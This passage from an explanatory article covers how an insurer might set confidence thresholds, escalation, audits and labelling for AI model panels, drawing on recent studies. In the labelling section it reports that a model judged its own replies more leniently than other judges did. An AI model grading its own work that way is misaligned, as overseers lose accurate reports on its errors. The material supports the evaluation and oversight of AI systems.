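| Get the schedule and send the file to a reviewer | 35 | 3% | 47 |

Raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.95 is worth 0.35 × 400 = 140, so the schedule is worth getting if it costs less than 140. A reviewer with only the same incomplete file can do little better than the panel. Even if experience with similar claims raised the reviewer's accuracy to 0.62, the gain would be 0.02 × 400 = 8, which is less than the review's cost of 20.

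In the second row, review is worse than acceptance even though 0.60 is far below the threshold of 0.92, because that threshold assumes reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. On this file they are wrong 40% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 1 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.55. An insurer that measures its reviewers' error rate on complete files will overestimate their accuracy on incomplete ones.

A missing fact is worth at most (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss without it. If the models estimated that 95% of travellers had no winter sports cover, the schedule would be worth at most 20, so requesting it at a cost of 15 would save at most 5 on average. A document that couldn't change the answer, such as a second copy of the hospital invoice, is worth nothing.

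The invented insurer in the earlier example can't tell from the flag alone whether a file is incomplete. Sixty percent of the files flagged for low-confidence unanimity were. Suppose the insurer first looks for a missing document in every flagged file, which costs 15 per file. The incomplete files then cost 35 each, as in the table. The complete ones cost 47 each, because the search finds nothing and the file still needs a review that costs 32. The average is about 40 per flagged file.

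If the insurer sends every flagged file to a reviewer who decides using only the documents already in it, the average cost is about 121. Looking for missing documents first would be cheaper even if only one flagged file in ten were incomplete.

The advantage of looking for documents first nearly disappears if reviewers notice that the schedule is missing and request it themselves. Sending files to reviewers first then costs about 41 on average, practically the same as looking for documents first, and costs less when fewer than about 56% of flagged files are incomplete. An insurer can test how its reviewers handle incomplete files by giving them some old files with a document removed and counting how often they ask for it.

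### Why one threshold can't serve every model

The cost rule gives a threshold for the probability of being right, but the same stated confidence can correspond to different probabilities in different models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the differences can be. Five models and three trained people labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. They could give each message one or more of 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", or none. The models also stated their confidence.

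The middle column below shows how often the human coders agreed with a model's codes at different levels of confidence. The last column comes from a separate test, in which an education researcher compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. It shows how often the researcher preferred the model's set to a human coder's, counting only clear preferences.

| Model | Stated confidence and agreement with human coders | Expert preferred the model |
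|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Agreement rose steadily from 17% in the lowest band to 83% at 0.9 or above | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Agreement was nearly flat from 0.5 to 0.9 and higher only above that | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agreement was 37 points higher at high confidence than at low | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | Agreement rose from 27% to 64%, but confidence never went above 0.9 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Agreement was 43 points higher at high confidence, but uneven at the low end | 37.3% |

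A threshold just above 0.9 would send all of GPT-4o's work to review, including the codes with stated confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, which the human coders agreed with 64% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 would give reviewers more work without picking out worse codes. Only Claude Opus 4.8's confidence separated better codes from worse ones across its whole range, so an operator could set its threshold almost anywhere and still get some benefit.

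The cost threshold therefore applies to corrected confidences, and some models may have no answers that reach it. In the earlier worked example, Claude Fable 5's corrected confidence never went above 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, the insurer would accept none of its answers, and with a threshold of 0.92, its most confident answers would be too close to the threshold to decide whether to accept them.

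The expert's preferences show a problem with using agreement to set thresholds. On average, the models' codes overlapped much less with the human coders' codes (0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the human coders' codes overlapped with one another (0.52). Yet in the 515 clear choices between a person's coding and a model's, the expert preferred the person's 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

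The human coders seem to have shared habits in how they applied some codes. They agreed fairly well about when a message concerned English language arts skills, but when a coder and a model disagreed about that code, the expert supported 61% of the models' uses of it and only 30% of the coders'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had used the code too narrowly, but they consulted only one expert, and another might have sided with the coders.

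The expert liked Gemini 3.5 Flash's work, even though the model's stated confidence was nearly useless below 0.9. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence tracked agreement better than GPT-5.5's, but the expert liked its work less than GPT-5.5's. An insurer that chose a model for the quality of its answers couldn't assume that the model's confidence was also good for sorting claims.

The same problem could arise with old insurance claims. Suppose handlers tended to refuse skiing claims whenever the schedule was missing, and the insurer counted their decisions as correct. The panel's refusals would then look accurate, and the correction curve would raise a stated confidence of 0.60 towards certainty. To set a threshold for skiing claims, the insurer needs cases where someone later established what the customer had bought.

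### Telling the model the threshold

The insurer could put the threshold in the prompt and tell the model to answer only when its confidence is above it, instead of checking the confidence of each answer afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for tests of language models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

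Under their proposal, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.50, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.90.

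This is Chow's rule in different units. As *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows, a model loses 1 point relative to a perfect score by not answering and 1/(1 − *t*) points by answering wrongly. Substituting these losses for *R* and *L* gives a threshold of *t*. An insurer with *R* = 20 and *L* = 400 has a threshold of 0.95, so it would tell its models that a wrong answer loses 19 points relative to not answering.

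The proposal works only if models change their behaviour when the penalty changes, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

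In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models hardly changed how often they declined to answer, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Also telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

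The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the stated confidences outside the model. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidences were much too high and many wrong answers still met the threshold.

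Other models have responded to a stated threshold, but not accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the threshold in its instructions rose. But when its calibrated confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was about 46%, it declined half the time, although it should always have answered because its confidence was above the threshold.

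The wording of the prompt may explain some of these differences. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that added line, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. An insurer that saw a model decline 91% of questions might think the model was applying a strict threshold, when the added line was mostly responsible.

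Training didn't fix this reliably. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90. At 0.30, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.50. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 93%.

Part of the difficulty seems to come from doing several things at once. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave six older models questions where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should always have refused. On graduate-level science questions, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When offered the same payoffs as a gamble, with no question to answer, they refused at least 93% of the time.

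Using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the final decision helped when wrong answers carried a large penalty. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. When the penalty was small, the separate calls slightly lowered the models' average score.

The routing rule keeps the threshold outside the models because software can compare their confidence with it without error. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of accepted answers, but the decisions can still be bad. When Moon corrected the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to a harder set, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. An insurer could make the same mistake by correcting its models' confidence on car claims and using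 the same correction for travel claims.

### When reviewers run short of time

The cost rule treats each claim separately, but the claims sent for review share a limited number of reviewers. If the threshold sends 300 claims a day to a team that can handle 200, the queue grows by 100 claims a day.

*R* should include the cost of delay. Suppose a review takes reviewer time worth 12 and each day of delay costs 4. With a two-day queue, a review costs 20 and the threshold is 0.95, assuming perfect reviewers. With a seven-day queue, a review costs 40 and the threshold drops to 0.90. The insurer then accepts more claims without review, including some on which it expects to lose nearly 40. Reviewing one of those claims would take reviewer time worth only 12, so hiring another reviewer probably makes more sense than keeping the lower threshold.

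Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same effect from queueing theory. As reviewers get busier, their best policy is to check only the riskier AI outputs and let more of the others through. The average wait before a review starts is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+c^2}{2}\times s$$

where *ρ* is the share of reviewers' capacity in use, *s* is the average time per case, and *c* is how much that time varies relative to its average. When reviewers are busy 80% of the time, the first factor is 4. At 95% it is 19, so about a fifth more work makes the wait almost five times as long.

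Lowering the threshold shortens the queue at first, but some of the extra errors come back as complaints. The same reviewers handle these complaints, which often take much longer than an ordinary review, so both *c* and *ρ* rise. An insurer that lowers its threshold during a busy month may have a longer queue the month after. This prediction comes from a mathematical model, and an insurer could check it by tracking how many unreviewed claims return.

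If the team can't review everything below the threshold, the claims most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

$$\text{review value}=\frac{\text{risk of error}\times\text{repairability}\times\text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

where repairability is how far a reviewer could correct the error from the available evidence.

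The skiing claim has a 40% risk of error. If a reviewer without the schedule could correct only one such error in twenty, the review value would be 0.40 × 0.05 × 400/20 = 0.4. Another claim has a 10% risk of error and a complete file, and a reviewer would correct 97% of such errors, so its review value is 0.10 × 0.97 × 400/20 = 1.94. The second claim should go to the reviewer first, while someone else looks for the skier's schedule.

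Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But the evidence could correct about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by review value, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

The test favours their method, because the researchers created the errors themselves and gave each type its repairability score. The ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were often the hardest to correct. An insurer might reasonably send a wrongful refusal of a large claim to a senior handler even if the handler is unlikely to correct it.

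Any queue built from stated confidence will miss errors that models make confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied answers to financial questions when reviewers could check only 20% of them. Methods that used only the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while reviewing answers at random would have caught about 20%. Probes caught 26% to 40%, but they need access to the models' internals. Reviewers should therefore still spend the planned share of their time on the routing rule's random audits, even when the queue of low-confidence claims is long.

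## Testing thresholds on labelled cases and after deployment

An insurer can estimate a suitable threshold from its costs, but it needs claims with known answers to measure how many accepted decisions are wrong at that threshold. It takes a random sample of past claims and establishes the right answer to each. It then runs the panel on them and calculates coverage and the accepted error rate at several thresholds. The insurer chooses a threshold using one part of the sample and tests it on the other.

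Suppose the insurer labels 1,000 claims and uses 500 of them to choose the threshold. The system accepts a claim if all five models agree and their average corrected confidence reaches the threshold. The correction curves come from other claims.

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong | Accepted error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 80 | 16% | 0 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
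| 0.95 | 140 | 28% | 1 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 210 | 42% | 4 | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.85 | 270 | 54% | 9 | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 68% | 10 | 2.9% | 4.9% |

The curve of accepted error rate against coverage usually rises, because each lower threshold lets in less confident answers. A flat curve would mean that confidence isn't separating right answers from wrong ones. The dip in the last row is probably luck, since only one of the 70 extra claims was wrong.

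### How many cases are enough

The insurer wants fewer than 5% of accepted claims to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.97 it found no errors in 80 accepted claims, but a system with a real error rate of 2% would also make no errors in 80 claims about one time in five. The last column of the table allows for this by giving the highest error rate that the results don't rule out with 95% confidence.

The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of *n* accepted claims in a row without an error would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>. The insurer needs that chance to be 5% or less:

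$$0.95^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

Finding no errors in 59 accepted claims supports the conclusion that the error rate is under 5%. For a rate under 1%, the same formula with 0.99 gives 299 claims. Each error found raises the number needed.

| Errors found | Accepted claims needed for "under 5%" | Accepted claims needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
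| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures count accepted claims only. At 42% coverage, the insurer would have to label about 140 claims to get 59 accepted ones, and about 710 to get 299.

With the smallest sample, a good panel will also often fail the test. A panel whose true error rate is 2% should pass a 5% test, but it would get through 59 claims without an error only 30% of the time. With 181 accepted claims, the insurer can allow up to four errors, and the same panel would pass 70% of the time.

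### Why trying many thresholds breaks the claim

Each of these tests has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too risky. If the insurer tested ten such thresholds on ten separate samples, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Thresholds tested on the same claims share most of their data, so this maximum is lower, but it is still above 5%. The insurer would also tend to pick whichever threshold had the luckiest result. In the table, 0.80 passes on its own and offers the most coverage, although the stricter 0.85 fails.

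One remedy is to make each test stricter. With ten thresholds, the insurer could allow each test a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which would raise the number of error-free claims needed from 59 to 104.

Splitting the sample avoids this penalty. The insurer can compare as many thresholds as it likes on the first 500 claims, as long as it tests only one on the second 500. Suppose it tests 0.90, which accepts 215 of the new claims and gets 5 wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is 4.8%, so the insurer can still say the rate is under 5%. If the test had failed and the insurer had chosen another threshold, the second 500 claims would have become part of the data used to choose it, and the next test would have needed new claims.

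### The guarantee in Trust or Escalate

It is also possible to choose a threshold and get a guarantee from the same data. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for models that compare two replies and pick the better one. An answer counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The procedure works as follows:

1. The user sets a tolerated error rate α and an accepted chance δ that the guarantee fails.
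2. The user lists the thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
3. Starting with the strictest, the software counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculates the upper limit with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the limit is no higher than α, the software moves to the next threshold. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

With α and δ both at 5%, the thresholds 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 in the table above pass, and 0.85 fails. The procedure stops there and chooses 0.90, so it never reaches the lucky result at 0.80.

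The fixed order is what removes the need for a stricter test. To end up with a threshold that is too risky, the procedure must first pass the strictest of the risky ones. That is a single test, and its chance of a false pass is at most δ. So

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{true error rate at the chosen threshold}\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

where the probability is over the random draw of labelled cases.

If the strictest threshold accepts only 20 claims, the upper limit on the error rate is 13.9% even with no errors, so an insurer with a 5% target would have to stop at that first threshold. The insurer should instead start at a threshold that accepts at least 59 claims, and should choose it without looking at which answers were wrong.

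Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, setting the target for agreement with people at 90% and δ at 10%. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, with 500 labelled cases each time. Their full method starts with a cheap model and passes low-confidence cases to stronger ones, dividing δ among the models.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
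| GPT-4 Turbo, accept at a confidence of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second row shows the results when an operator takes the threshold directly from the curve. This approach missed the target in more than half of the runs. The full method corrected this and reduced coverage by only two points. Its misses were narrow, and its worst run still had 88.6% agreement.

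The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but a poor signal means low coverage. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was a poor signal, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both question sets used to compare signals. The researchers instead showed the model examples of several annotators' choices and averaged the probabilities it then gave, which raised the AUROC to 0.72 and 0.76.

The main assumption is that the labelled cases come from the same source as the cases the system will handle later. *Trust or Escalate* tested a mild change by taking the labelled replies from different chatbots than the later ones, and at least 90% of runs still met the target. A move from car claims to travel claims would be a much bigger change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which such guarantees failed after the data changed, unless someone verified them again.

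The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted cases. An insurer could meet a 5% error target overall while getting 2% of car claims and 20% of skiing claims wrong. If it wants a guarantee for skiing claims, it needs enough labelled skiing claims to run the procedure on them alone.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tried a similar arrangement with current models. Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability for each option, judged which of two replies was better. If its highest probability was at or above the threshold, its verdict stood. Otherwise the pair went to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement. Because Jev's confidence is a label probability that the model computes, the results may not hold for stated confidence.

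The researchers chose a threshold of 0.90 on 96 pairs and froze it before looking at 1,610 others. The system accepted 68.5% of Jev's verdicts and escalated the remaining pairs, which contained 85% of Jev's errors. It was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

The other judges gave their probabilities in writing when asked, and these stated confidences were often a worse filter. On JudgeBench, the harder of the two sets of pairs, 12% of Jev's errors had a confidence of 0.90 or more, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore have let most of Gemini's errors through.

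A threshold chosen on mixed cases could fail on the hard ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.70. This threshold worked on the easier pairs but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose it.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing. Both allow the combined system to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The first uses the measured difference, and in repeated draws it chose a threshold that broke the limit 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels it had. The second requires

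$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\ge -0.02$$

where *d̄* is the average difference in accuracy over *n* labelled pairs and *s*<sub>d</sub> is its standard deviation. With about 100 labels, this rule broke the limit about 5% of the time, and in under 1% of draws when each set of pairs had its own threshold.

A hundred labels are enough here because the test compares two systems on the same pairs, so the mistakes they share cancel out. For the same reason, the test doesn't put a limit on how high the actual error rate could be. When Jev gave one option a probability of 1, it was right 97.8% of the time by the supplied labels. GPT-6 Astra was right and wrong on the same items as Jev, except for 2 of the 2,332, so escalating them to the stronger model would have corrected almost none of the errors.

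In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the second rule chose stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it saved only a quarter of the cost. No threshold would have worked for one type of task. When Jev checked general replies for made-up content without any reference text, its average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC was 0.498, about the level of chance.

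### Testing the low-confidence floor

These tests check the threshold for accepting answers. The insurer also needs to know whether unanimous answers below the confidence floor are worse than those above it, and a random sample may contain too few answers below the floor to tell. On the fact-checking platform Lenz, at most 2% of claims had a unanimous verdict with low average confidence, so 1,000 random claims would include at most about 20.

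The insurer should therefore sample the two groups separately. Say it labels 200 unanimous claims below the floor and finds 70 wrong (35%), then labels 200 above it and finds 10 wrong (5%). The difference is 30 points, with a 95% interval from about 23 to 37, so unanimous claims below the floor do have a higher error rate. Smaller differences need more labels, and the insurer would need about 320 claims in each group to reliably tell an error rate of 15% from one of 8%.

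The combined sample's 20% error rate doesn't apply to the insurer's unanimous claims as a whole. If only 5% of those claims fall below the floor, their overall error rate is 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.5%.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on database queries with human verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.04 on cases the model had flagged and 0.42 on a random sample, so an operator who looked at only one of these samples would have misjudged the system.

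### Deleting the fact that decides the claim

A higher error rate below the floor still doesn't show that the floor finds incomplete files. To test that, the insurer can take complete files, delete the deciding document and run the panel again. The results below are invented. They cover 200 skiing claims in four versions and match the insurer's flag rates in the earlier example.

| Version of the file | Unanimous, below the floor | Unanimous, above the floor | Split |
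|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 184 | 10 |
| Irrelevant document deleted | 7 | 182 | 11 |
| Irrelevant fact added | 8 | 181 | 11 |
| Policy schedule deleted | 80 | 90 | 30 |

The flag caught 80 of the 200 incomplete files (40%, confidence interval about 33% to 47%). Another 30 would have gone to review because the models disagreed. The other 90 would have passed without review, with high confidence, and the insurer should report that number alongside the 80. None of those 90 answers would be based on what the customer had bought, though some would still be right.

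The second and third rows check whether the panel reacts to any change in the file, as the placebo hints did in the city-guessing game. Some models do. *DERELAB* (2026) compared how far models' confidence moved after relevant and irrelevant updates. On the easy problems, GPT-5.1's confidence moved 1.29 times as far after relevant updates as after irrelevant ones. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was only 0.68, so irrelevant updates affected its confidence more.

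Removing evidence can even improve the answers. Brilli and Georgila (*Identity or Evidence?*, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 whether drug programmes had advanced past mid-stage trials, using a file of genetic evidence on each. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6% when they removed the file. The model could apparently recall many outcomes from the names of the gene and the disease. Removing the file also changed the prompt's length and format, so the researchers couldn't tell what caused the rise. They also recommend a positive control, which is a change that is certain to matter. When they added a line that gave the right answer 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 96.2%, which showed that the test could detect useful evidence.

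Stated confidence was a weak guide to accuracy in that experiment. Accuracy varied by 63 percentage points across ten conditions, while average confidence varied by 12. When given a false identity for each case, the model was right 20% of the time but stated an average confidence of 71%.

The insurer should measure confidence as well as answers, because answers often stay the same after the deletion. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a sentence that supported the answer to a question and, separately, another sentence of exactly the same length. In 63% to 78% of the pairs in their development data, neither deletion changed the model's answer.

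Where the answer stayed the same, they checked which deletion had lowered the model's probability for that answer more. It was the supporting sentence in 53.9% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Comparing the model's scores for every possible next word identified the supporting sentence in 82.7% of pairs. Although the test used internal probabilities from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, it suggests that confidence in an unchanged answer may not fall reliably when its support is removed. Comparing next-word scores requires the complete file, so it can help in a test but not on a live claim whose schedule never arrived.

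*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested 200 removals of information from patient records, half involving information critical to whether the patient suited a trial and half involving irrelevant information. The system's confidence score fell more when critical information was removed. The score was meant to measure whether the record contained enough information, which may be why it worked better than ordinary confidence in an answer.

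A handler has to check each deletion, because the premium on a receipt might still show that the traveller bought winter sports cover, and then the file isn't really incomplete. Files made incomplete by deletion may also be tidier than naturally incomplete ones, so the insurer should add any real cases where it discovered a missing document later.

### Who supplies the labels

Having another model mark the answers would be cheaper, but the mark can depend heavily on which model or person gives it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the last message in medical conversations. Four models replied and then judged whether each reply had dealt properly with the missing text, for example by asking a question. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

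The model judges approved 66% to 84% of those replies. The stricter clinician approved 52% and the more lenient one 70%. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the failure rate would be 16%, a third of the 48% that the stricter clinician found. All four models approved 31 of the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. Agreement among models therefore cannot replace a human label, particularly when the question is whether another model should have been less sure.

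The results also depended on the choice of clinician. Judged against the more lenient one, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. The sample was small, and the automatic deletions often failed. Of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies, 14 were still answerable, which is another reason to have people check the deletions.

A model also shouldn't grade its own answers. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies in the full set to be overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30% on average. If an insurer used a panel member to label the panel's answers, the labels could be too lenient in the same way.

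If the insurer can't afford enough human labels, it can measure the marking model's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with two rates, which come from comparing the model's marks with human ones. Suppose the model marks 90% of right answers as right and 70% of wrong answers as wrong. If 95% of accepted claims are really right, it will mark 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87% of them as right. The insurer can then work backwards:

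$$\frac{0.87+0.70-1}{0.90+0.70-1}=0.95$$

Without the correction, the error rate would appear to be 13% instead of 5%. But wrong answers are rare among accepted claims, so the insurer needs many human labels to measure how well the model recognises them.

People disagree as well, and combining their labels can hide it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of 400 descriptions of software changes. Only 21% received the same score from all six raters for how well the description explained the reason for the change. When handlers disagree about a claim, such as whether the traveller skied recklessly, the insurer should keep each handler's label, because counting the panel as simply right or wrong would be misleading.

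Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when the target is strict. If handlers wrongly mark 2% of right answers as wrong, a perfect panel will appear to have a 2% error rate and will almost always fail a test that requires a rate under 1%. In the Jev study, a person checked 26 factual items that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra were marked wrong on, and found that 24 of the supplied labels had no support in the evidence. The insurer should recheck every apparent error among accepted claims and a sample of the apparent successes, since rechecking only the errors would make the panel look better than it is.

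### Auditing accepted claims

After launch, only the claims sent to review get a human answer. If the insurer updated its correction curves from those claims alone, it would learn nothing about the answers above the threshold. Complaints can't replace human checks of those answers, because customers are unlikely to report that the insurer wrongly paid their claims.

So the insurer has to pick accepted claims at random and find the right answer to each. Suppose it checks 100 a month and investigates if it finds five or more errors. If the true error rate is 2%, this raises a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the audit detects it 56% of the time in the first month and 92% of the time within three. An insurer that can't accept a three-month delay needs to check more claims each month.

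Wrongful refusals cost customers more than wrongful payments do, so the insurer may want to check a larger share of refusals. To estimate the overall error rate, it should then calculate the error rates for refusals and payments separately and weight each by how common that decision is.

### Retesting after a change

A new model can change what a given confidence means even if the claims stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about systems that use one model to score another's replies. It checks for the problem by labelling a fresh sample and testing whether the corrected scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the operator must refit the correction or stop claiming that it holds. After replacing a panel member, the insurer can likewise compare average corrected confidence with accuracy on a fresh labelled sample. It should also check the claims near the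 threshold separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

Retraining a model can stop the confidence floor from working. Laya, the small decision model that Khan and T tested, had an average confidence of 0.57 without the deciding passage. Two retrained versions averaged 0.67 and 0.83 without it, close to their confidence with the passage included. A floor of 0.65 would have flagged a typical case with the passage missing under the original model, but not under either retrained version. The insurer should repeat both the deletion test and the accuracy test after any change of model.

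Changes to the prompt also need testing on labelled cases. In the audit of the database system, the original prompt led the model to flag too many good queries. The researchers tried four other versions, and all four made the model miss too many bad queries instead.

The error rate can change when the mix of claims changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose 2% of accepted car claims and 12% of accepted travel claims are wrong. If 90% of accepted claims are for cars and 10% are for travel, the overall error rate is 3%. If a busy ski season raises the travel share to 40%, the overall rate doubles to 6%. Separate thresholds and audits for each type of claim would prevent the increase or at least reveal it.

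A supplier can update a hosted model without announcing it. To catch such changes, the insurer can run the same few hundred labelled files through the panel every week and compare the answers and confidences with the previous run. This needs no new labels. A few differences are normal. For example, 7 of Jev's 350 JudgeBench verdicts changed between two rounds of the same study. If average confidence or the share of claims below the floor shifts suddenly, the insurer has reason to stop accepting claims automatically until it has tested the threshold on fresh claims.
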